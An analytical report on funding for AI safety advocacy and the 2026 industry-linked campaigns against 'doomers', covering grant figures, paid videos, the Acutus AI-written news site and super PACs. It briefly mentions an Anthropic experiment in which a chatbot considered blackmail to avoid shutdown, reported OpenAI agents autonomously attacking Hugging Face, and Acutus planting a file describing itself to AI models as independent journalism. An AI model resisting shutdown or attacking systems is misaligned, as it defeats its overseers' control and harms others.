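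That comparison can't show what "propaganda money" did, since China and the United States differ in many other ways. According to Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter, Reletter's *AI PANIC*, years of talk about human extinction failed to resonate with the public. The Seismic Foundation, which works on the safety side, similarly found that people ranked existential risk last among their worries about AI, after job losses and damage to human relationships. If donors had bought American opinion, Americans would presumably worry most about existential risk, since that is the donors' concern.

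The largest figure comes from a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, which dates the report to late April in its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026). According to the group's summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, donors linked to effective altruism and Anthropic had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. About 86% of the total, then, had not yet been given. Most of the pledged money comes from promises by Anthropic's co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth, which could go to any cause.

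The grant records look quite different once AI safety is separated from everything else.

| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt's total | Over $1 billion | Existential risk groups, including $665 million from one institute |
| Bull Moose, already spent | $5.9 billion | Donors' giving across many causes |
| Bull Moose, Coefficient Giving's part | $3.9 billion | All of its grants, including global health |
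| Bull Moose, political giving | $611 million | Personal political donations |
| Coefficient Giving in 2025, all causes | Over $1 billion | Money from Moskovitz, Tuna and other donors |
| Coefficient Giving in 2025, AI safety | $351 million to $409 million | The range depends on which grants count |

The last two rows come from Berger (2026), *2025 Letter from the CEO*, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). AI safety made up between a third and two fifths of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, up from a much lower share in earlier years. Longterm Wiki, a compilation of public records, gives an older cumulative total of about $336 million, or 12% of all grants since 2014. Much of the rest went to global health. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save the most lives per dollar, got $300 million from Open Philanthropy for 2023 to 2025 and expected another $175 million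 in 2026. Buzzetti's *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence* describes the whole $6 billion as spending "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes," although that total includes global health grants for things like malaria nets.

Moskovitz is a major Democratic donor. Bull Moose counts $135 million in political donations from him, all to Democrats. But *DustinBucks* (Schleifer, 2024) reports that he spent up to $100 million in the 2020 election cycle to defeat Trump, a goal that had little to do with AI. His political donations were personal gifts, not grants to AI safety researchers. According to Bull Moose's summary, 99.8% of all $611 million went to Democrats, but Buzzetti applies that percentage only to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees.

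Press coverage blurred the distinctions further. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article that described the $611 million as going to candidates, AI safety organizations and dark money groups, which spend on politics without having to name their donors. Bull Moose Project's *About Us* describes it as a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, a legal form that lets it keep its donors secret too. Pixel Envy also notes that Bull Moose shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which a former Trump chief of staff oversees.

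Distinguishing a donor's personal political gifts from his grants may not help the experts much with Republicans. Furnas and colleagues found that congressional staffers prefer information from think tanks that share their ideology, and a donor's party is an easy way to guess a grantee's. Republican staffers can dismiss an AI safety researcher because Moskovitz gave money to Democrats in 2020, even if the researcher has never given money to a politician.

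The critics' figure of $1 billion is also becoming too low. The 2025 figures in Manifund's table add up to about $566 million, nearly three quarters of it from Coefficient Giving, and the amounts expected for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. Both sums count some money twice, and the forecasts are rough. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast that Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, would direct $350 million in 2026, and the November version lowered this to $200 million. Still, AI safety philanthropy probably now exceeds $1 billion a year. Public records don't show all of it. Coefficient Giving's grants database leaves out a $160 million grant that it announced in July 2026.

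A growing share of the money will come from AI companies' own wealth. Manifund expects $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) predicts well over $100 billion for philanthropy once OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Some funders have taken precautions. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that, by default, it donates its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. These are good rules, but they may reassure specialists more than voters. In the experiment by Barrios and colleagues, voters gave researchers almost no extra credit for contractual independence.

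### Paid videos

For most of the past decade, the donors tried to persuade elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that in 2026 some safety groups were also paying to reach the public. The Frame Fellowship brought together about a dozen experienced video makers for eight weeks and required them to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, though they could cover job losses instead of extinction. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects in about a year, and its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month.

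ControlAI, a British nonprofit, paid to reach audiences that it couldn't attract on its own. The videos on its YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views combined in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and ControlAI's sponsored episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science series, got 1.8 million.

The groups discussed these payments openly with reporters, and Green acknowledged the sponsorship while saying he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. The payments don't look covert, and the groups don't seem to have controlled the message tightly. But viewers need to see a sponsorship disclosed in the video itself, even if the groups have told a newspaper about it. Someone who watches a creator for tips on using AI has no reason to suspect that a fellowship sets a quota for the subject.

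Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses* also lists three Open Philanthropy grants, worth $7.3 million in total, to the animation channel Kurzgesagt between 2021 and 2023. The entries mention video production and translation but not AI, so a critic would need to check the videos before counting the grants as funding for AI publicity.

### Errors the experts could have avoided

Sensational titles are the most avoidable error. One of ControlAI's collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You." At the Frame Fellowship's closing event, Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, described an unsuccessful video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder," based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.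 An expert who later cites the experiment to a skeptical senator may have to explain that nobody was murdered. The researchers who ran the experiment couldn't have stopped Spartz from changing the title, but the fellowship's organizers put him on stage to advise other creators.

Safety advocates have also created suspicion by hiding things they could have defended in public. In April 2023 Alstott emailed several policy groups a proposal for licensing AI developers, which had already gone to about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the groups to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal wasn't final, which may be true, but a draft that 40 staffers have seen is already part of the policy debate. Horizon's claim not to screen for beliefs had a similar problem, because Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the program would consider people who shared its interest in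 global catastrophic risks. The document also said it didn't require any particular worldview, so publishing it would have done little harm.

A more recent example comes from a hostile source, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. It reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First, which called itself a movement of "everyday people," without advertising that they worked at the center. Coefficient Giving had given the center more than $12 million. The Dossier calls the movement fake but accepts that well-known conservatives who share the movement's concerns, such as Glenn Beck, may be sincere. If the account of the founding is accurate, naming the founders' employer on the website would have had little downside and would have removed most of the scandal.

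The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* makes a weaker accusation about the Tarbell fellowship, which gets much of its funding from Open Philanthropy and pays reporters to cover AI at outlets such as Bloomberg and NBC News. Placing reporters in a newsroom gives a donor some influence over how much the newsroom covers AI, but it doesn't show that the donor controls what they write.

Weiss-Blatt's most serious accusation is that effective altruists misled recruits. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* quotes years of online discussions in which members recommended attracting people with global poverty and introducing them to AI risk later. In 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, argued that existential risk couldn't be the movement's public face. The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that supporters should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. Weiss-Blatt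 concludes that the concern for poverty was a mirage, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of millions of dollars that went to GiveWell. But the recommended pitch was misleading and avoidable. Some members said so at the time, and a 2019 guide told local organizers to mention several causes so that newcomers wouldn't feel tricked.

Missed predictions are harder to judge, because most warnings have no date. Fortune (2026) puts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, while *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) puts it at 10% to 50%. No event short of a catastrophe could prove either range wrong. The closest thing to a clear miss came in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Waiting was reasonable,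 and anyone who warns about new technology will raise some false alarms. Experts can still avoid bold claims without evidence. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt accuses the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter of making such claims.

### How well the experts' replies hold up

The experts' defenders often answer that many worried researchers have no connection to these donors. Alexander, who is mainly arguing against the idea that AI companies invented the danger, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics without company affiliations. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority.

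The survey is good evidence that the worry exists well beyond the donors' grantees, though it isn't entirely independent of their money. Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* records $345,000 from Open Philanthropy to AI Impacts, the group behind this series of surveys, for an expert survey that may have been an earlier edition. The grant didn't buy the respondents' opinions, but worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. A 10% chance of disaster also doesn't mean that disaster is close, so the survey is compatible with the Philadelphia Inquirer's report that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

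People who gave up money to issue a warning are more convincingly sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, risking $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic in 2026. But donors who pay for fellows, reports and videos can still cause Congress to hear sincere people's views more often than the share of the profession holding them would justify. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen skeptical researchers made roughly this complaint.

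Another common reply is that the leading figures were worried before the money arrived. This is a good reply for some of them, such as Dario Amodei, who discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and three years before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority. Alexander also quotes a podcast from July 2017, but by then Open Philanthropy had started funding the field, and that year it gave $30 million to Amodei's employer for safety work. Taken literally, the reply fails for Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, since both became prominent public critics only in 2023. There is better evidence of their independence, since both were already famous enough not to need a grant, and Hinton left Google to speak freely.

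The defenders are also right that funding can't settle whether a claim is true. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. But lawmakers can still reasonably consider who pays, including when venture capitalists say the risk is imaginary. Funding matters most when someone simply states a probability of extinction, because the listener has little to go on except the speaker's judgment. It matters least for a published test that another laboratory can repeat.

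### The charge from the left

Critics on the left cite many of the same ties but conclude nearly the opposite, that warnings about AI risk help AI companies. Salon (2024) points out that Tallinn, who warns that the race to build superhuman AI could kill everyone, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and put in $25 million. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of human-level AI makes the companies' race look inevitable and gives governments an excuse to neglect harms AI is already causing.

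The most detailed recent version of this charge is Kayser-Bril's (2026) *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, which argues that AI executives distract regulators with talk of future disasters rather than copying the tobacco industry's demand for more research. Kayser-Bril notes that European officials' documents on AI risk didn't mention societal collapse in 2021. In September 2023 the European Commission's president repeated an open letter's warning about extinction and praised the companies' voluntary rules at almost the same time. Some executives had called for a pause on new models that spring but never paused work on their own.

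The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the weaker rules, and Kayser-Bril only speculates about what the executives intended. Amodei's 2013 discussion also rules out the simplest version of the charge, in which companies made up the danger when regulation approached. But even a sincere warning can be good for business, because it makes a product sound powerful and can persuade politicians that only its makers understand it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes how the public obviously responds when companies warn about more powerful AI, by asking why they are racing to build it. Independent experts then have to overcome this suspicion even though they don't work for those companies.

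The theory of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors, makes the clearer prediction that the largest developers will welcome strict safety laws. But Google, Meta and OpenAI objected to SB 1047, and Anthropic gave it only qualified support after winning amendments. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed licensing in 2023 because it looked like "picking winners." Companies may still like weaker rules that they could easily meet, so this evidence counts against the theory mainly for strict proposals.

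Kokotajlo, a critic of the industry, accepts part of the left's criticism. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many safety advocates risk being "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them, though he denies that they raise the alarm to help the companies. Lawmakers can check this for an expert by asking which rules the expert supports that the companies oppose.

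## The 2026 messaging campaign against "doomers"

Both AI safety groups and their opponents paid to spread messages about AI in 2026. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, paid for videos on TikTok and Instagram, and contractors for the nonprofit and the super PAC used several anonymous accounts and a website with invented reporters. Journalists and a watchdog group uncovered most of this between April and June. In September a researcher's resignation kept AI risk in the news for weeks, and people with ties to the industry joined a much more open attack on "doomers."

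### Build American AI's paid videos

Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, but its executive director, Nathan Leamer, has said that Leading the Future "funds my crew." According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run Leading the Future. Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm where Leamer used to be a vice president. Vlasto has worked for prominent Democrats and speaks for the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs.

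The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of the videos when SM4, the marketing agency running the campaign, invited her to take part. She then wrote an article for WIRED, and the Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reprints much of it. The agency offered creators deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. A staff member told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important." Build American AI supplied sample lines in which the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying to win the AI race, worries about the country getting "personal data from me and my kids," and ends with "I'm Team USA!!!"

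The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and daily life. In a briefing document, Build American AI said it now wanted left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. One of the early creators, Uche Madson, told her 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important to invest in American AI. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, calls the videos "undisclosed influencer ads." That isn't quite right for Madson and another creator, Megan Linke, who labeled their posts as advertisements but didn't name the advertiser, a political group.

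Hank Green had acknowledged ControlAI's sponsorship, and Build American AI could have asked the creators in its campaign to be equally open without losing much. Viewers who knew who was behind the message might still have agreed with what it said about China.

These scripts didn't attack any AI safety expert. If they harmed the experts, they did so by making their advice look dangerous to follow, since a safety rule that slows American companies can seem to help China. Leamer made that connection himself in the spring of 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online discussion of AI risk with two American safety advocates and two Chinese AI experts. Leamer wrote that Sanders had invited "2 members of CCP-controlled organizations" to an "anti innovation party," and reposted a comment accusing a senator of endorsing surrender to China. The remark about the guests' employers had some basis,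 since one of the Chinese experts came from Tsinghua, a state university, but it doesn't show whether the guests were right about AI.

NonZero, a newsletter that favors international cooperation on AI, compares this tactic to McCarthyism but accepts that Leamer hasn't tried to get anyone fired. The comparison is overheated, but the newsletter is right that the accusation makes a treaty with China look disloyal and domestic rules look like unilateral disarmament. Many people worry about losing to China without being paid to, which makes the effect of the paid messaging very hard to isolate.

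### Influencers on the right

A second marketing firm seems to have run campaigns for a conservative audience. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November 2026 that over 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers." Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, noticed that the influencers' links passed through the same tracking address before reaching the articles. Some of the final web addresses listed Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm, as the source of the click. Old code from the firm's web app described paying creators for "conversions," such as a click or a sign-up.

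This is good evidence that Urban Legend tracked the links, and fairly good evidence that it paid the people who posted them. It is much weaker evidence of who paid Urban Legend. Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, but only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks. Urban Legend declined to comment.

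The campaigns also had mixed targets. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that the Trump administration was right about selling chips to China. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. A group whose largest donors include OpenAI's president would have little reason to pay for attacks on OpenAI, so these campaigns probably had several clients with different aims.

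### Acutus and its invented reporter

In April 2026, a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at the safety advocacy group Encode, to request an interview. Chen was writing about an AI bill in Tennessee for the news site The Wire by Acutus, and would accept only written answers. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct and publishes Model Republic.

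Chen almost certainly doesn't exist. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston describes running all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three articles as human. Detectors can be wrong, but the site's code also contained evidence of automated reporting, including a "Generate Story Draft" button, a field of suggested questions for an "AI interviewer," and references to a "reporter agent" that uploaded interviews.

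Acutus, which described its articles as "independent reporting," also exposed its editing records. Once someone began resolving the problems an automated reviewer had flagged, the review typically took 44 seconds, and publication followed about 10 seconds later. The operators published 42 articles even though the reviewer's final verdict was that they needed revision.

Only about 15% of the articles concerned AI. Those articles criticized Anthropic and states that regulated AI, and blamed journalists and activists for violence against OpenAI. PauseAI, a group that wants AI development to stop, says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that Chen had also contacted it about "escalating anti-AI radicalism."

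Johnston connected Acutus to Leading the Future through a chain of business relationships. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, who runs the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Novus listed Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive, Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. Tom's Hardware repeated Johnston's account of these connections, and Futurism called them "not a smoking gun."

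That caution was sensible, because the connections were real but none showed that the super PAC had paid for an article. Acutus had a stronger connection to Novus itself. It had published articles that suited the drug industry and home builders in New Hampshire, whose trade groups were also Novus clients, and had quoted Hynes as a source.

Leading the Future then said, in a statement quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, that a third-party vendor appeared to have used Acutus "without our knowledge" and that it had dismissed the vendor. The statement links a contractor for the super PAC to the site, but it doesn't establish who chose the targets or whether anyone at Leading the Future approved them.

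Critics claimed more than this evidence supports. The Tech Oversight Project wrote that Leading the Future was "behind" the fake news site, and PauseAI wrote that the trail of ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI. Safety advocates who want lawmakers to trust them on technical evidence should have been more careful, especially since the admitted facts were already embarrassing for the super PAC.

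Four posts on X reach few people, so Acutus can't have changed many voters' minds. Its operators may have hoped to influence chatbots instead, since they allowed AI companies' web crawlers to read the site and added a file describing it to AI models as independent journalism. The site could also hurt individuals. John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns on AI risk, had suggested on a podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the danger. Acutus named clients of Sherman's unrelated video business and said it had asked each client whether they would keep working with him. Sherman's remark was reckless, but it probably wouldn't have spread beyond the podcast's listeners without the article, so both seem to have contributed to any harm he suffered. There is no sign that he lost a client as a result.

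### "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer"

Lorenz and Johnston next traced two anonymous X accounts to Build American AI. "Doomers are dumb" mocked safety advocates, while "John Doomer" posed as one. According to their description, quoted in Obsolete, John Doomer claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away, called AI's supporters "organic drone[s]," and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage data centers. In one post, the account replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911."

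That post appeared two weeks before an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. People associated with the super PAC later blamed inflammatory language from safety advocates for attacks on Altman. Nobody has shown that the attacker saw the post.

In June, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind multiple anonymous accounts, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The admission makes the link to the accounts firmer than the link to Acutus, which Johnston first had to infer. It doesn't show who asked for the posts. This was the second time in about six weeks that one of the two groups had blamed a contractor.

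The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says that people tied to the super PAC did almost all the work of spreading the accounts' posts. It names Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. It also treats John Doomer as a deliberate attempt to frame safety advocates. That is possible, but the account's name sounds like a parody, and the vendor may have meant the posts as satire. Even so, a stranger who came across one might not recognize it as satire.

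John Doomer makes it harder to divide blame between experts and opponents. A contractor for the opponents invented this extremist, so real experts could not have prevented the posts by behaving better. They can only reduce the damage by condemning violence so early and clearly that a fake sounds unlike them.

### OpenAI's role

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. OpenAI says they donated in a personal capacity. On June 1, 2026, the company wrote that it did not direct the super PAC or have "visibility into their operations," and said political groups working on AI should not use astroturfing, meaning paid campaigns made to look as if they come from ordinary people.

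Leamer had given a different impression a month earlier, on May 3, when he told Transformer by text that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." Asked later who did what, he wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI.

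Both accounts could be mostly true if Leamer was loosely calling Brockman's money OpenAI's. But "a say" implies influence, and Leamer was in a good position to know. OpenAI's chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, also advised on setting up the super PAC, though OpenAI says he has no current involvement. There is decent evidence that OpenAI helped create the organization, disputed evidence that it has influence over it, and no public evidence that it ordered Acutus or the anonymous accounts.

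Lawmakers may not care much about the distinction between OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices regularly say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If that is typical, experts who disagree with the super PAC also appear to disagree with OpenAI, a leading AI developer whose technical judgment many staffers have good reason to respect.

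The exposure also hurt the groups. OpenAI employees confronted Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May, and the June statement followed. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois safety bill, after OpenAI did, but only once the legislature had passed it. In Transformer's view, the super PAC's affiliates were trying to satisfy both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, whose positions on state laws had begun to diverge. OpenAI's employees may therefore have done more to soften the campaign than its targets did.

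### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

OpenAI had already confronted some of its critics under its own name. In 2025 it subpoenaed Encode, the Midas Project and several other nonprofits. It sought their communications about Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional company, and about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode about its work on SB 53.

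Kwon explained that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating. Calvin, who said a sheriff's deputy had served the papers at his home, called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics. It was reasonable to ask about Musk's money in a case that Musk had brought, but the question about SB 53 is much harder to justify on those grounds.

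*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Kwon and Sacks separately suggested in the same week that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaire backers. Safety groups told Zeff they saw this as an attempt to scare them. A subpoena can leave a small nonprofit with legal bills and worry even if it turns up nothing, so honest conduct is only a partial defense.

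### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade," and added that this was not a marketing stunt. The thread got more than 100 million views in a day and 173 million by late September. Those figures include repeat visits and people scrolling past, so the thread had fewer readers than views. Still, no earlier warning from an AI researcher seems to have spread as far.

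Coxon's message was not new, but Fortune argues that it succeeded because the public was ready to hear it. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, ChatGPT was five months old, most people were still amazed by it, and data centers weren't a political issue. By September 2026 the industry faced a backlash, and news had recently broken that OpenAI agents had autonomously attacked Hugging Face. Senators as different as Sanders and the Republican Ted Cruz responded to Coxon's warning. Fortune says politicians could not safely have made the same claim earlier.

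Heads of AI companies soon gave the warnings some support. Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier," and Altman and Musk also endorsed developing ways to pace the most advanced AI, so that models don't get out of control once AI starts to develop itself. More than 1,000 employees of AI labs had backed the same idea in July. None of these endorsements by itself obliged a company to delay a model, so they were a much smaller commitment than slowing down.

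The executives' support probably both helped and hurt the experts' credibility. Critics had a harder time calling the danger a fringe belief when the people selling the technology took it seriously. But their support also let opponents say that safety rules were a plan to protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition, and conservatives in Engagious' focus groups had found warnings from these same executives unconvincing.

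### The backlash

Opponents quickly questioned whether the alarm was real. *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026), a repost of an editorial from the site Issues & Insights, argued that stories don't suddenly become popular by accident, so the panic "can't be organic." *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* (Dragu, 2026) asked whether the warnings were an excuse for global control.

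The editorial's argument proves too much. Stories do sometimes spread because an audience is ready for them, and the recent attack on Hugging Face and public anger at data centers explain this one well enough. Obsolete adds that no paid campaign can buy 100 million views in a day, or the AI industry would have a better image. That isn't conclusive, since safety groups do pay for publicity and could have helped the thread spread, but money alone clearly doesn't produce this kind of reach. If Acutus had any readers, nearly all of them found it somewhere other than X.

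Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out who was driving the attacks. Using AI tools, Johnston searched X for chosen keywords and collected over 10,000 posts. Johnston then identified dozens of accounts promoting the case against safety advocates and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult," tying AI safety to the "woke left," criticizing the evaluator METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

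Johnston then counted how often each kind of post appeared over time, and how often each account posted about each subject each day. All the lines of attack had existed before Coxon resigned, but each rose sharply right afterward. Finally, Johnston looked at who the busiest accounts belonged to. Many had ties to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, or the anti-regulation group Alliance for the Future. The All-In podcast, which has ties to the White House, was another source.

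Johnston also found heavy posters among critics with no known industry ties. They included Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger," as well as some on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who regard fears about AI as industry hype. These critics matter for explaining why the experts lost standing, because Adams and Stewartson would probably agree on very little else, and there is no evidence that anyone paid either of them to doubt the experts.

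### How much the analysis can prove

Johnston's method shows that people with industry ties took a large part in the backlash, but it can't show what share of it was theirs. Johnston started from keywords that would find attacks and then focused on the accounts that made them, so a political operative who posted every day was much more likely to appear in the data than an ordinary user who posted one skeptical comment. To estimate the industry's share, Johnston would have needed a random sample of posts about AI safety.

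The spike after September 8 is also weak evidence of coordination, because so many people were talking about Coxon that week. In a hypothetical case, a group of accounts usually writes 50 posts a day about AI, including 10 attacks on safety advocates. If Coxon's thread raised that to 500 posts and 100 attacks, the graph would show a tenfold surge even though the accounts were no more hostile than before. Plotting attacks as a share of all their posts about AI would avoid this problem.

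People who share an employer, a donor or a podcast audience can also react in similar ways without a plan. Better evidence of coordination would be leaked talking points, payments for particular posts, or many accounts using the same unusual wording within minutes. Dowdell's tracking links come closer, since they connect posts to a firm that pays for results. Johnston describes them as "signs" of an industry push, which is about the right description of the September evidence.

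Johnston has an obvious stake in the answer. The Midas Project campaigns against the industry, OpenAI subpoenaed it, and Johnston says an anonymous account linked to the same political network targeted him. None of this makes the data wrong, and Johnston mentioned the critics without industry ties and accepted that well-funded safety groups deserve scrutiny. But a reader who praised the Acutus investigation also asked Model Republic to say who was behind the publication and where its money came from. Model Republic should make this information easy to find, because it investigates other people's hidden funding.

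### METR and the limits of careful conduct

METR is a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are. It is a useful case for judging whether careful conduct protects an expert's credibility, because its reputation is based on measurements rather than predictions of doom. In 2025, it published a randomized trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. An organization trying to exaggerate AI's power would probably not have publicized that result.

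Opponents attacked METR anyway, often enough in September that Johnston made criticism of it one of the nine categories. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay on pacing probably drew attention to groups like METR. If so, the attacks followed METR's growing political importance rather than a mistake in its research. Dan Hendrycks had similarly predicted that investors would oppose SB 1047 whatever it contained.

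So careful conduct doesn't prevent attacks, but it may still limit the damage they do. Counting hostile posts can't show whether it does, and nobody appears to have measured how much lawmakers or officials trusted METR before and after September. The evidence from the earlier experiments is mixed. Attacks on motives did damage in Barnes and colleagues' experiment, which is bad news for an evaluator whose opponents connect it to effective altruism. But critics from outside the field did less harm in van Antwerpen and colleagues' experiment, which may work in METR's favor because most political operatives have never evaluated an AI model.

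METR also benefits from having AI companies, government specialists and other researchers as its main readers. They can check its methods and probably pay little attention to a thread about doomers. But a Republican congressional aide who has never read a METR paper might have heard nothing about it except the claim that it belongs to a left-wing network.

Some of the criticism of METR may have been fair. An evaluator that depends on AI companies for access to their models has a conflict of interest, and a reasonable person can doubt whether its tests predict how models behave outside the laboratory. The size of Johnston's METR category shows how much attention METR got, but we can't tell from it how much of the criticism was unfair, because his categories don't separate objections like these from insults.

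### What the campaign achieved

The September backlash did not calm the public, if that was its aim. The Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI's salience, or how much it was on people's minds, rose more in one week than in the previous year. News organizations covered AI risk seriously for weeks, and many lawmakers called for regulation. The Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos polls from late September and October still found widespread concern about AI and majority support for new rules.

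These polls can't rule out that concern would have risen further without the backlash. Blue Rose's measure also covers attention to AI, which attacks on doomers could have increased. But if the campaign had seriously weakened public worry about AI, the later polls should show some sign of it, and their headline figures show none.

The polls are less informative about whether people trusted the experts. Someone can fear AI more after reading Coxon's thread and also come to believe that the organizations warning about it have a hidden agenda. No before-and-after surveys of trust in AI safety experts seem to exist for September 2026, as they do for climate scientists around Climategate. Trust among Republicans would be the most informative figure, since calling the experts "woke" would probably reduce their trust first.

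Johnston believes the effort was working in many ways, and points to the White House. Around the time President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax, the White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism." This shows that the attack on the experts had reached people with the power to ignore their advice, but not that the campaign persuaded them. Johnston also counts the White House among the accounts that spread the attacks, and Sacks had been using the same language since 2025, so officials there may have been supplying the message rather than receiving it.

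## Industry super PACs in the 2026 elections

AI investors and executives also spent heavily on the 2026 elections to make lawmakers afraid of acting on the experts' advice. They copied a method that had apparently worked for the cryptocurrency industry two years earlier.

### The cryptocurrency model

In 2024 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter in California and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost, according to Piper's *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026). Fairshake also spent money on friendly candidates in both parties.

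These races mattered mostly because other politicians were watching. No super PAC can afford to fight every lawmaker who wants to regulate its donors. But a senator who has seen a colleague lose after $40 million of hostile spending may decide that a cryptocurrency bill isn't worth the trouble, and the super PAC gets its way without spending more. This works only if lawmakers believe that they could be targeted next and that an attack would hurt them.

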